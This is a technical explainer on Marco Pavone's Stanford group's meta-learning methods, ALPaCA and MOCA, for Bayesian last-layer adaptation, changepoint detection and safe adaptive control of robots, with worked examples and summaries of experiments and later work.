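# Marco Pavone's work on meta-learning for online Bayesian regression and adaptive control

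## The problem in 2018: robots that meet conditions they were not trained on

Marco Pavone is a roboticist at Stanford University and the chip company NVIDIA. From 2018 onward, his Stanford group, with collaborators at MIT, developed methods that let a robot adjust to new conditions from a few measurements. These methods do most of the learning beforehand. Engineers gather data from many related conditions, such as flights in different winds, and train a neural network on all of them so that a small, fast calculation can fit it to the current conditions during operation. The earlier methods, ALPaCA (2018) and MOCA (2019–2020), predict how a system will behave and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The later ones, from 2021, train the controller itself.

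As of late 2026, Pavone is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, where he directs the Autonomous Systems Laboratory, and vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research at NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's profile *Marco Pavone*. He earned a doctorate from MIT in 2010 and worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before joining Stanford, according to Stanford University's biography *Marco Pavone*. His NVIDIA group concentrates on self-driving vehicles and is expanding into drones, legged robots and humanoids. Its home page, *Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research (ASPIRE) Group*, lists the calibration of uncertainty and online monitoring among its safety topics, so the group still addresses the concerns of the 2018 work. In an interview summarised by AI4I, an Italian AI institute whose scientific committee he heads, Pavone described the goal as robots that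 act safely "even in conditions different from those anticipated during the design phase".

### Why a trained model goes out of date

Many controllers and planners rely on a model of the robot's dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and the motor commands. Engineers can fit such a model to recorded data, but the dynamics change with conditions. A 1 kg drone that picks up a 0.5 kg parcel needs 50% more thrust to hover, so a model fitted to the empty drone will sometimes predict a climb when the loaded drone would sink. Wind also changes how a drone moves in response to the same command. A self-driving car has to predict the motion of other cars, which varies with the driver even though the cars' physics stay much the same.

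*Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, 2018) describes all such cases in the same way. A measurement y equals f(x; θ) plus random noise, where x is the input (for a robot, its state and command) and θ is whatever is unknown but fixed for the time being. Each setting of θ is one task. For a pendulum, θ was its mass and length, each of which the researchers varied between 0.5 and 1.5. For human drivers, they used recordings of 19 pairs of people who had to swap lanes with each other in a simulator without speaking or colliding. There θ amounts to driving style, which nobody knows how to express as a number, but the researchers did not need to do so.

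With a formula for f and a probability distribution over θ, the standard approach would be to average the predictions over the values of θ that fit the measurements so far. Usually the formula is unknown, and even with it the average can be impossible to compute. A cruder option is to train one fixed model on the pooled data from all tasks, but that model describes a roughly average pendulum and doesn't adapt to the actual one as more measurements arrive. Retraining the whole network during operation takes more data and computation than are available in a fast control loop.

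### Bayesian linear regression on features

Pavone's group started from a model simple enough to update exactly. It computes a list of numbers φ(x), the features, from the input, and predicts y as a weighted sum of them:

y = Wᵀφ(x) + noise, with noise variance σ².

In the simplest case, a person picks the features. The group uses the outputs of a neural network's hidden layers as the features, and W is the network's last layer. Only W changes during operation, which is called last-layer adaptation.

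Before any data arrive, the model needs a starting belief about W, the prior. For a single output this is a Gaussian distribution with mean W_0 and covariance σ²P_0⁻¹. The matrix P_0 is a precision: the larger it is, the firmer the belief. Now stack the features of the first t measurements as the rows of a matrix Φ, and the measured values in Y. The updated belief, the posterior, is again Gaussian, with

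P_t = ΦᵀΦ + P_0

W_t = P_t⁻¹(ΦᵀY + P_0W_0)

and the variance of the next measurement at an input x is

(1 + φ(x)ᵀP_t⁻¹φ(x)) σ².

Each measurement adds to the precision. The new mean is an average of the old mean and the data, weighted by the precision of each. In the variance, the 1 is the measurement noise, which more data cannot reduce, and the second term is the remaining uncertainty about W. The robot can update its estimate as each measurement arrives, without storing old data. The computation per update grows with the square of the number of features and does not depend on the number of past measurements.

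With one feature, φ(x) = x, W is a slope. Suppose W_0 = 1, P_0 = 1 and σ² = 0.04. At x = 2 the model predicts 2.0 with variance (1 + 4) × 0.04 = 0.20, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.9. A measurement at x = 2 then gives y = 3, just outside this interval. The precision rises to P_1 = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and the slope becomes W_1 = (2 × 3 + 1 × 1)/5 = 1.4. After this one measurement, the prediction at x = 2 is 2.8, most of the way from 2.0 to the measured value, and its variance has dropped to (1 + 4/5) × 0.04 = 0.072.

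Suppose instead that P_0 had been set to 100, which expresses a very firm belief that the slope is 1. The same measurement then moves the slope only to 106/104, about 1.02. The prediction at x = 2 becomes 2.04 with variance 0.042, a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.4, although the robot has just measured 3 at that point. Bringing the slope to 1.4 would take a hundred such measurements. The formula for P_t contains the inputs but not the measured values Y, so the interval narrows at the same rate whether the data agree with the model or contradict it.

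A weak prior does little harm when the model has a single slope, but it matters more with 16 features, because one measurement determines only one combination of the weights and the prior determines the other 15 directions. Badly chosen features are worse, because no amount of data can correct them. The model in the example can't represent a constant offset, so at x = 0 it will always predict 0 with variance 0.04, even if every measurement there is 1.

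Harrison and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a test with sine waves of random height and phase. They left the update out of training for one version of their network, which is roughly how others had been attaching Bayesian last layers to ordinary networks. Given a few points from a new wave, that version's uncertainty shrank, but its predictions were wrong. The exact formulas therefore give good predictions only if φ, W_0 and P_0 are good, and in 2018 it was an open question how a roboticist should obtain them.

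### Gaussian processes

The usual tool for regression with uncertainty in robotics was the Gaussian process, or GP. A GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The user supplies a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Given data, the GP returns a mean and a variance at every other input. Bayesian linear regression is a special case. For example, the slope model above is a GP with mean x and kernel 0.04xx′. Other kernels correspond to infinitely many features, which makes them very flexible.

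The default choice is the squared exponential kernel, s² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where s² sets how far the function varies from its mean and the length scale ℓ sets how smooth it is. These two parameters are about the only places to put prior knowledge. An engineer may know that only a payload's mass is uncertain, but no value of ℓ obviously expresses this. A single length scale also fits badly when a function is smooth in one region and jumps in another, as happens when a foot touches the ground. And with this kernel, an observation at one input is informative only about nearby inputs, so the robot has to visit a region before the model improves there. This is a poor fit for a robot that should recognise a heavy payload from one or two movements, though Harrison and colleagues grant that a designer worried about safety may welcome the caution.

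Computation time is the other limit. Exact GP regression uses a table of covariances between all pairs of data points, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of points. At ten measurements a second, a robot has 100 points after 10 seconds and 1,000 after 100 seconds, when each full solve takes a thousand times as much computation. On a simulated one-legged hopper, Harrison and colleagues found that GP regression soon became too slow for real-time use. Approximate methods existed, and for those that summarise the data with a fixed number of representative points, computation grows only linearly with the data, so the paper's description of approximations as quadratic at best is too pessimistic.

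Researchers had also tried using features from a neural network as inputs to a kernel. This eases the problem of prior knowledge, but one such method, the manifold GP, needs training data from the system it will model, and a drone carrying an unfamiliar parcel has no such data.

### Meta-learning and MAML

Meta-learning drops that requirement. Its training data are a collection of tasks, each with its own small dataset, and training imitates what will happen later. For each task the algorithm adapts the model to one part of the data and scores the adapted model on another part. It then changes the shared parameters v so that the average score after adaptation improves:

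minimise over v the average, across tasks i, of loss_i(Adapt(v, training data of task i), evaluation data of task i).

A model that does badly before adaptation can still score well here, provided a little data puts it right.

The best-known version in 2018 was model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine had introduced the year before. It adapts by taking a step of gradient descent, v_i = v − η∇loss_i(v), where η is the step size, and it learns a starting point v from which such steps work well. MAML needs only a differentiable loss, so it applies to nearly any network. Because it adjusts all the weights instead of the last layer alone, it can change more than a model with frozen features.

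The slope example shows a drawback of adapting by gradient steps. With a starting slope of 1, the single measurement y = 3 at x = 2, and the squared error (3 − 2v)² as the loss, the gradient at v = 1 is −4. With η = 0.1, one step gives 1.4, exactly the Bayesian answer. A second step gives 1.48, and further steps approach 1.5, which fits the measurement exactly, including its noise. With η = 0.25, the first step overshoots to 2. The step size and the number of steps therefore control how far the estimate moves from its starting value, as P_0 did, but they do so implicitly, and somebody has to tune them. Harrison and colleagues report that extra steps can make MAML overfit when measurements are few, as they are just after a robot's conditions change.

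Basic MAML also returns a single adapted network with no variance. If a planner receives a slope of 1.4, it has no information about whether that estimate came from one measurement or a thousand. By 2018 several groups had built probabilistic versions, some of which can represent beliefs that a single Gaussian cannot, such as "the driver will either stay in lane or cut across". These versions typically rely on sampling, which takes time.

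The adaptation rule does not have to be a gradient step, however. Other researchers had already fitted the last layer by least squares, which has an exact solution that can be differentiated through during training. ALPaCA instead uses Bayesian linear regression for this step, and learns φ, W_0 and P_0 together.

### Adaptive control

Keeping a drone on course takes control as well as prediction, and control engineers had been working on adaptive control since at least the 1950s. An adaptive controller combines a feedback law, which computes the motor command from the robot's state, its target and some adjustable parameters, with a rule that changes those parameters while the robot runs. In the classical setting, which *Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (Richards, Azizan and colleagues, 2021) takes as its starting point, the unknown force is a weighted sum of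 features, A·y(q, q̇). Here q and q̇ are the robot's position and velocity, y is now a list of features instead of a measurement, and A holds unknown constants. The controller takes the command it would use without the disturbance, subtracts its current estimate of the force, Â·y(q, q̇), and keeps adjusting Â according to the tracking error. This can cancel the force only if the motors can push directly against it, and engineers call such a force a matched uncertainty. A sideways gust on an ordinary quadrotor is not matched, because the rotors push only along the craft's own axis and the craft has to tilt first. Â need not reach the true A, as long as the estimated and true forces agree along the path the robot actually takes. But the rule can only reweight the features it has, and the classical stability proofs assume that those features are the right ones. The equations of motion supply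 the features for a payload on a robot arm, but the right features are hard to write down in advance for air swirling around rotors or for an arm that handles all sorts of objects. A controller can instead train a neural network or a GP during operation, but the computation slows the control loop, and engineers still have to tune the controller's gains.

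## 2018–2020: learning the prior, and detecting when conditions change

James Harrison, Apoorva Sharma and Marco Pavone designed ALPaCA (Adaptive Learning for Probabilistic Connectionist Architectures) for conditions that stay the same while measurements come in. They then worked with Chelsea Finn, the first author of MAML, on MOCA (Meta-Learning via Online Changepoint Analysis), which allows conditions to change.

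### Training ALPaCA

The datasets for the training tasks can come from recordings, for example of many different drivers, or from a simulator in which the engineer draws the unknown conditions at random. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and, for each one, a random number t of context points.
2. Compute the posterior W_t, P_t from those t points with the closed-form formulas.
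3. Predict the task's remaining points and score each prediction by its log likelihood.
4. Backpropagate the score through steps 3 and 2, and adjust W_0, P_0 and the network's weights together.

With a single output, the score for one held-out point is

log(1 + φᵀP_t⁻¹φ) + (y − W_tᵀφ)² / ((1 + φᵀP_t⁻¹φ)σ²),

and lower is better. The first term grows with the predicted variance. The second is the squared error divided by that variance, so it becomes large when the model is both wrong and confident.

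The slope model from the previous section, again with W_0 = 1 and σ² = 0.04, shows how this score sets P_0. If a task's context point is y = 3 at x = 2 and its held-out point is y = 2.9 at the same input, the weak prior (P_0 = 1) predicts 2.8 and scores 0.7, while the firm prior (P_0 = 100) predicts 2.04 and scores 17.9. If another task's slope is close to 1 and its two points are 2.0 and 2.1, the weak prior again scores 0.7 and the firm one scores 0.3. Over many tasks of these two kinds, the firm prior has the lower average score only if fewer than about one in 40 are like the first. Training therefore fits P_0 to the actual spread of the tasks, which an engineer would otherwise have to guess. Because t is random, the same prior has to predict well after one measurement and after thirty.

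The gradient also reaches the network, and pushes it towards features whose weighted sums can describe every task in the collection.

During operation the network stays frozen. The robot stores P⁻¹ and the product Q = PW, and each new measurement changes them by

P_t⁻¹ = P_{t−1}⁻¹ − (P_{t−1}⁻¹φ)(P_{t−1}⁻¹φ)ᵀ / (1 + φᵀP_{t−1}⁻¹φ)

Q_t = Q_{t−1} + φyᵀ

after which W_t = P_t⁻¹Q_t. The first line is a rank-one update: it subtracts a matrix built from a single vector, so the robot never has to invert P. With 32 features the work per measurement is on the order of 32², or about 1,000 operations, where a fresh inversion would take on the order of 32³, or about 33,000. In the slope example, P⁻¹ goes from 1 to 1 − 4/5 = 1/5, which agrees with the precision of 5 computed earlier.

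### ALPaCA's experiments

Harrison and colleagues tested ALPaCA on two families of artificial curves, two simulated machines and one set of human driving data. They reported nearly all results as plots of error against the number of context points.

The sine waves varied in height from 0.1 to 5 and in phase from 0 to π. With 16 features, ALPaCA estimated nearly the whole wave well after one point, and its variance was close to zero within five. These waves suit last-layer adaptation unusually well because each is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, so two ideal features would be enough. The researchers chose the other family of curves to be hard. Each function started at −1, ended at +1 and switched between the two values at three random places. No short list of features can represent a jump that may occur anywhere, so the network used here had 128 features. ALPaCA still followed the steps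 at least as well as Gaussian process (GP) regression, without the GP's large overshoot. The version trained without the update again became confident in wrong predictions.

They concede that the GP could probably have done better with a better-chosen prior. Its prior had a zero mean and the default squared exponential kernel, while ALPaCA had learned its prior from many examples of the same family. The comparison therefore shows how much training on related tasks helps relative to an untuned GP. It gives little indication of how ALPaCA would compare with a GP whose kernel had been fitted to the same examples.

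For the simulated pendulum and hopper, the model predicted the change in state over one time step. The pendulum swung freely. The hopper, a one-legged robot with a 12-dimensional state, had an unknown torso size and foot friction, and a separately trained controller kept it hopping while the researchers collected data. ALPaCA's error on both systems fell sharply within the first few measurements. MAML improved little with so few measurements, though the comparison covers only the error of the mean prediction.

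The lane-change data consisted of 1,105 episodes by the 19 pairs of drivers. The researchers cut each episode to 33 time steps, or 3.3 seconds, and trained on 1,000 episodes. The model had to use the positions and velocities of both cars to predict the next change in each. ALPaCA improved slowly and almost linearly on this task, without the early jump seen on the machines. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the data often have two modes, going straight and changing lane, which a single Gaussian can't represent. They describe the split between training and test data in terms of episodes, and with about 58 episodes per pair, the same people may well appear in both sets. If so, the result supports adaptation to a new episode more than adaptation to a new driver.

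The paper lists other limits. ALPaCA assumes Gaussian noise of known size, and for the simulated machines the researchers set that size more or less arbitrarily. They also left open how many training tasks it needs and how badly it overfits with too few.

### MOCA

When a drone drops its parcel in flight, the task changes between one measurement and the next. ALPaCA would keep combining data from before and after the drop, and its intervals would keep narrowing. The 2018 paper suggested letting old data fade at a fixed rate, but this also discards useful data when nothing has changed. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates the run length, which is the number of past points that belong to the current task. It does this by using a meta-learned model such as ALPaCA inside Bayesian online changepoint detection, a method Ryan Adams and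 David MacKay published in 2007.

MOCA keeps a separate posterior for every possible run length. The posterior for run length 0 is the learned prior, the one for run length 1 uses only the latest point, and so on back to the start of the recording. Each run length also has a probability, and MOCA averages the posteriors' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. When a measurement arrives, MOCA multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the new point under the corresponding posterior, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It then adds the point to every posterior, which raises each run length by one. Finally, it multiplies each probability by 1 − h, where h is the hazard rate, and assigns probability h to run length 0.

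This example uses h = 0.1 and groups all the longer run lengths as "the old task continues". Before the new point, the probability of a change is 0.10 and the probability that the old task continues is 0.90. If the point has likelihood 0.5 under the prior and 0.02 under the old task's posterior, the products are 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 and 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the probability of a change rises to 0.050/0.068, or about 0.74. Before the next point, MOCA assigns 0.66 to a task that is one point old, 0.24 to the old task and 0.10 to another change. If the next point again has likelihood 0.02 under the old task, and 0.8 under the one-point posterior, the old task's probability falls below 1%.

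Detection depends heavily on the hazard rate. With h = 0.01, the same first point would have raised the belief in a change only to 0.20. A change is also detectable only if the prior gives the new data a reasonable likelihood. A very wide prior spreads its probability so thinly that the old task's model can give the new data a higher likelihood even when it fits them poorly.

Every operation in this procedure is differentiable, so the researchers could run it along a recording with unmarked task changes, add up the prediction losses, and train the features and prior by backpropagation. On its own, ALPaCA needs training data sorted by task, which is difficult or impossible to get for much real data. The researchers trained on stretches of 100 time steps. MOCA treats the start of each stretch as a new task, so very short stretches make changes look more frequent than they are.

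For classification they devised a counterpart to ALPaCA called PCOC (probabilistic clustering for online classification). A network maps each image to a list of features, and PCOC models each class as a Gaussian in feature space with an unknown centre. It starts from learned priors over the centres and the class frequencies, and updates both exactly as labelled examples arrive. It assigns a new image to the most probable class, given the image's features and the class frequencies. Because PCOC also models which images are likely, MOCA can detect a change from the image alone, before making its prediction. With ALPaCA it needs the measured output, so it always makes at least one prediction before it can react.

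### MOCA's experiments

Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with sliding-window methods, which use the same kind of meta-learned model but always adapt it to the last 5, 10 or 50 points. Where they knew the true task boundaries, they also compared MOCA with an oracle that was given those boundaries.

| Test | What differs between tasks | Model inside MOCA | Result against sliding windows |
|---|---|---|---|
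| Sine waves | Height and phase | ALPaCA | Better at all hazard rates tested |
| Wheel bandit | Radius of the high-reward zone | ALPaCA | Better at low hazard rates, equal at high ones |
| Basketball players' movements | The player's intention | Recurrent network | Better |
| Rainbow MNIST | Colour, rotation and size of handwritten digits | PCOC | Better, and near the oracle at low hazard rates |
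| miniImageNet | Which kind of photograph represents each of five classes | PCOC | Better at all hazard rates tested |

On the sine waves, MOCA usually detected a change after one point and performed close to the oracle. Detection took longer when a point from the new wave happened to lie near the old one. Colour made Rainbow MNIST easier. The digits came in seven colours, so six in seven changes were visible before MOCA had to classify anything. On miniImageNet, MOCA performed well below the oracle at every hazard rate.

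The wheel bandit is the hardest of these tests for change detection. At each step the algorithm receives a random position in a disc and picks one of five actions. One action gives an average reward of 1 at every position. Each of the others gives 2 in its own quadrant beyond a certain radius, and 0 everywhere else. The radius changes without warning. If it moves from 0.5 to 0.6, only positions between those two values can reveal the change, so most steps provide no information about it. MOCA had lower losses than the windows when changes were rare, but lost this advantage when they were frequent, because the radius often changed again before enough informative positions had come up.

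Nobody knows when the players' intentions changed in the basketball data, so there was no oracle. The researchers judged from plots that the detected changes matched recognisable moves, which is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate. ALPaCA did worse than the recurrent network on this data, perhaps because a player's hidden state keeps changing within a move, while ALPaCA treats everything unobserved as fixed.

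One result on the sine waves supports training on unsorted data. Harrison and colleagues gave two models the true boundaries at test time, and the model trained without boundaries did better than the one trained with them. They attribute this to early training, when a model can make confident but wrong predictions that produce huge losses, whereas MOCA always keeps some weight on the prior. Adding a tiny weight on the prior to the loss of the model trained with boundaries closed the gap. On the two image problems, however, training with boundaries helped when changes were frequent.

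MOCA assumes that conditions change abruptly, which rules out common gradual changes such as a battery slowly losing voltage. It also assumes that each new task is drawn independently of the last, and it doesn't reuse what it learned about earlier tasks. A drone that alternates between the same two parcels therefore has to learn each one again at every pickup. The number of posteriors and the time per step both grow with the length of the recording, although a step took only about 7 milliseconds on a graphics card after 25,000 points. Discarding improbable run lengths would cap the computation per step during operation. The researchers didn't do this in training because they needed a discarding method that kept the procedure differentiable. Neither the MOCA paper nor the ALPaCA paper used the learned model to control a robot.

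### Later models

Harrison, by then at Google DeepMind, returned to Bayesian last layers to estimate the uncertainty of a model trained on a single dataset. ALPaCA's exact likelihood works for many small datasets, but with one large dataset, computing each gradient requires all the data at once, and the resulting uncertainty tends to be too small. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) therefore treat the last layer's mean and covariance as ordinary trainable parameters. They maximise a lower bound on the likelihood that splits into a sum over data points, so the model can be trained in small batches with almost no extra computation. The method does not train across tasks, and the paper leaves fast adaptation by recursive updates to future work.

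Its regression results were mixed. Compared with a last layer trained on the exact objective, it had a better likelihood on three of six standard datasets, a worse one on two and the same on one. At least one other method beat both on every dataset. It did much better on a wheel bandit with a fixed radius, where its cumulative losses were a third to a half lower than those of the best alternative. By November 2026 the method was established enough to be included in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises it for placing uncertainty only in the final linear layer and for always predicting a Gaussian, which cannot be skewed or heavy-tailed. For regression, both objections apply equally to ALPaCA.

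Function encoders stay closer to ALPaCA's original purpose. Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025), in *Function Encoders*, also train a set of neural-network features on many tasks and fit only their weights to a new one. But they fit the weights by plain least squares and train on squared error, so there is no prior and no variance. This helps when the new task lies far outside the training range, because least squares can follow the data to any weighted sum of the features, while ALPaCA's prior pulls its estimate towards typical tasks. In their tests, function encoders matched other methods on blends of the training tasks and beat them on tasks further away. With fewer measurements than features, though, least squares has no unique answer, and ALPaCA's prior was meant for this situation. *Function Spaces Without Kernels* (2025) adds regularisation to the fit. In its usual form, ridge regression,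 this amounts to a prior centred on zero, which the designer sets rather than learns from the tasks.

Other researchers have kept the learned prior. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) learns a prior of the same Gaussian form as ALPaCA's and updates it in closed form, but for linear systems.

The most direct recent use of ALPaCA's training idea is in *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which cites ALPaCA as a precedent. *RoboAda* aims to correct large pretrained robot policies, which turn camera images into motion commands and can't detect from those images that an object is heavy or a joint is weak. After each short burst of motion, a model of the normal robot is used to infer which commands would have produced the observed movement. Three Bayesian linear models represent possible explanations for the difference between those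 commands and the ones sent: nothing has changed, the robot scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on its state. *RoboAda* weights the models by how well they predicted each new observation, much as MOCA weights run lengths. The researchers learned the features and the prior precision by backpropagating through the closed-form updates. They trained on artificial changes to one robot's data, so they didn't need to collect data under many real conditions.

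In simulation, across five policies and eleven kinds of physical change, the average success rate rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. In a further test with random disturbances that average out to zero, one policy succeeded 58.9% of the time without correction. Using only the scale-and-shift model lowered this to 50.9%, because that model fitted the noise, while the weighted combination raised it to 62.8%.

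In *ARCADE*, Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025) tested change detection in real flights. Their model also combines frozen features with a Bayesian last layer and several hypotheses about when conditions changed. It keeps only a fixed number of the most probable histories, so its computation doesn't keep growing as MOCA's does. After a suspected change, it weakens the old posterior instead of returning to the original prior, so it retains some of what it learned earlier. In the tests, a quadrotor flew figure-eights with a swinging payload and released it in mid-air. With a 175 g payload at 2.5 metres per second, the average tracking error was 26.9 cm for a controller with a fixed model, 13.5 cm with Bayesian updates alone and 12.0 cm with change detection added. Most of the improvement over the whole flight therefore came from the Bayesian updates, although change detection also shortened the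 recovery after the drop.

Yadav and colleagues used a regulariser to keep their features from collapsing onto a few directions and set the width of the prior by hand, rather than training the features through the Bayesian update as ALPaCA does. The flights show that such a model can still track well, but they leave for future work a systematic study of the model's calibration when it is wrong.

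## 2018–2022: from calibrated uncertainty to safety guarantees

Harrison, Sharma and colleagues used ALPaCA in a controller the same year they published it. *Control Adaptation via Meta-Learning Dynamics* simulates a delivery drone that flies in a vertical plane with a random mass attached at a random point. ALPaCA predicts one time step ahead, and errors compound when a planner chains these predictions, so they also trained a version on predictions several steps ahead. With this version, a controller that never adapted failed in 2% of trials. A controller that adapted but treated the average prediction as certain did better on the control objective when it succeeded, but it failed in 7% of trials. When the planner also penalized the model's uncertainty, the drone still did well on the objective and no trials failed. This controller also needed the multi-step training, because it failed in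 13% of trials with a model trained on single steps.

Such a controller makes crashes rarer but does not bound their probability. Lew, Sharma and colleagues derived a bound in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020). In their problem, a robot has to reach a goal region without hitting obstacles or exceeding its speed and motor limits. Engineers know part of the robot's dynamics. The rest varies with the task, for example with the payload, and bounded random noise disturbs every step. The robot must reach the goal and satisfy every constraint at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability the designer is willing to tolerate.

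Many earlier planners constrained each time step separately, which is much weaker than constraining the whole run. If a robot is safe with probability 99% at each of 100 steps, and failures at different steps are independent, it gets through the whole run only 37% of the time. A designer could divide the allowed failure probability δ among the steps, but would need to know the number of steps in advance, and this robot can't know how long it will need to explore. A robot that has misjudged its payload also carries the same error into every step, so a planner has to track that error through the whole run.

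### Confidence sets that hold at all times

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The robot starts in a safe region, and a known controller can keep it there for every possible task and every possible value of the noise.
- For every task, some setting W* of the last-layer weights reproduces the unknown dynamics exactly, at all allowed states and commands.
- The prior is wide enough. In at least a fraction 1 − δ′ of tasks, W* satisfies (W* − W_0)ᵀP_0(W* − W_0) ≤ σ²χ²_d(1 − δ′).

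Here d is the number of features, and χ²_d(1 − δ′) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ′. Each of the robot's n state variables has its own weights and prior, and δ′ = δ/2n. The condition on the prior is weaker than calibration because a prior that is too wide also satisfies it, though it makes the robot more cautious.

Theorem 1 uses the assumptions about the features and the prior. It gives a confidence set around the current estimate W_t,

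(W − W_t)ᵀP_t(W − W_t) ≤ β_t²,

where

β_t = σ [ √(2 ln(√(det P_t / det P_0) / δ′)) + √(χ²_d(1 − δ′) · λ_max(P_0) / λ_min(P_t)) ],

and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With probability at least 1 − 2δ′, the set contains W* at every time t, however long the robot runs. The logarithmic term allows for measurement noise, and the other term allows for the distance between W* and the prior mean. The proof borrows its noise bound from the theory of bandit problems, where that bound already holds at all times together. Adding the failure probabilities of the n state variables gives δ.

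The slope model from the earlier sections shows how much this widens the interval. Let W_0 = 1, P_0 = 1, σ² = 0.04 and δ = 0.1. If the true slope is 1.3 and one measurement at x = 2 gives exactly 2.6, the new estimate is 1.24. An ordinary 90% interval runs from 1.09 to 1.39, while the confidence set runs from 0.92 to 1.56, more than twice as wide.

### Exploring before going to the goal

The planner samples many settings of the weights from the confidence set and simulates the robot with each one, keeping the weights fixed during each run because the payload doesn't change. The simulated paths form a tube of states that must avoid every obstacle and stay within every limit.

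In each round, the planner searches for commands whose whole tube ends in the goal region. If it finds them, the robot carries them out. If not, the planner searches for the most informative safe path that ends back in the starting region, measuring information by summing ½ ln(1 + φᵀP_t⁻¹φ) over the path and the state variables. This quantity is large where the model's weights are uncertain. The robot follows the path and updates the weights from the new data, and the planner again searches for a route to the goal.

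Lew and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot always has a safe exploration plan and never violates a constraint. If an obstacle blocks the only route, the robot keeps exploring safely forever. The theorem takes as a condition that exploration will make the goal reachable, which they do not prove. The proof also assumes exact tubes, but a tube built from a finite number of simulated runs can miss states the robot could reach.

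The theory motivated two additions to ALPaCA's training. One pushes the network's weight matrices towards orthogonality, so that the features duplicate each other less and their weighted sums cover more possible dynamics. The other penalises an upper bound on the eigenvalue ratio in β_t, which shrinks the confidence sets. In simulation, the robot reached the goal sooner with this penalty and still met the required success rate. But the penalty favours small sets, so an engineer has to check afterwards that the prior is still wide enough.

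### Simulations and hardware

The main test used a simulated free-flyer, a spacecraft-like robot that moves in a plane. It carried a payload that brought the total mass to between 25 and 60 kg and could shift the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. Lew and colleagues ran 250 random problems for each setting. A run succeeded if the robot satisfied all constraints and reached the goal.

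| Planner | Required success | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Full method, δ = 0.2 | 80% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| Full method, δ = 0.5 | 50% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| Average weights, no exploration | none | 19.6% | 37.2% |
| Generic random features, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The robot usually needed two or three exploration phases. The researchers had calibrated the prior of the planner with generic features, so they attribute its failures to features that couldn't represent the dynamics.

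These results agree with the theorem but test it only loosely. At high noise and δ = 0.1, the 95% interval around the measured 90.0% extends down to 86.3%. At low noise, the success rate hardly changed with δ, and Lew and colleagues suspect that most failures there happened because the sampled tubes were too small, which the theorem doesn't cover. The test problems also came from the same range of payloads as the training data.

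In a second simulation, a three-link arm with an unknown mass explored twice and then reached its goal, both with light links and with heavy ones. A planner that ignored the uncertainty in the weights violated constraints in both cases.

The hardware was a free-flyer of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table, with eight thrusters of at most 0.4 newtons each. In the run described in detail, the robot first measured the table's tilt by using almost no thrust. Two more exploration phases with larger forces revealed its mass and inertia, and it then reached the goal without violating a constraint. Other runs included grasping a payload and continuing to a second goal without further exploration. The planner that relied on average weights hit obstacles. Lew and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware, but they report that noisy data sometimes pulled the weights far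 off, the optimiser sometimes found no plan, and the gas sometimes ran too low. In these cases the robot stayed in its starting region.

Some of the theorem's conditions did not hold exactly in the table experiment. The theorem assumes a fixed task, but the robot's mass changes as it uses up gas. Lew and colleagues suggest combining their framework with MOCA to handle changing tasks, and note that this would need a new safety proof. They also show how to enlarge the confidence set when the features fit the dynamics only to within an error Δ. The added term contains a factor of √t, so a small error can matter more as data accumulate. They leave estimating Δ to future work.

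### Cancelling part of the uncertainty

Planning through a neural network is slow. On the free-flyer, a round of exploration planning took about five seconds. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control with Matched and Unmatched Uncertainty* (Sinha, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler method for robots whose known dynamics are linear. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. The robust version accepts only plans that satisfy the constraints for every disturbance within a stated range. If the designer treats the whole unknown force as a disturbance, that range can be so large that no acceptable plan exists.

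Sinha and colleagues borrow the remedy from adaptive control. They write the unknown force as f = f_m + f_u, where f_m is the matched part, which the motors can push against directly, and f_u is the rest. The controller subtracts its estimate f̂_m, so the disturbance that remains is

(f_m − f̂_m) + f_u + noise.

For example, a fully matched force might have an estimated size of 0.5, which may be off by 0.05, and the motor command might range from −2 to 2. The estimate may change as data arrive, so the method allows for a force of up to 0.6. A conventional planner has to treat this whole force as a disturbance. The new planner allows for a disturbance of 0.05 but reserves 0.6 of the motor's range in each direction to cancel the force, which leaves −1.4 to 1.4 for everything else.

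If a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the robot satisfies all constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. Like Lew and colleagues' proof, this one needs exact features. It also needs confidence sets that never grow. Bayesian updates do not guarantee this, so the controller accepts a new estimate only when its confidence set has shrunk. In simulations of a simple two-state system, the method handled unknown forces about twice as large as a conventional planner could, even when the motors could cancel only part of them.

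A longer version, *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022), uses ALPaCA to learn the features and the prior, and takes its confidence sets from Lew and colleagues' theorem. On a simulated drone in wind, the ALPaCA version performed well on its first run, while two versions with hand-set priors needed several runs, even though they had received 200 measurements from the test wind beforehand. When the wind came at an angle, the drone cancelled the vertical push but not the sideways push, which was not matched, so it settled slightly to one side of its target. Sinha and colleagues left hardware tests and changing conditions to future work.

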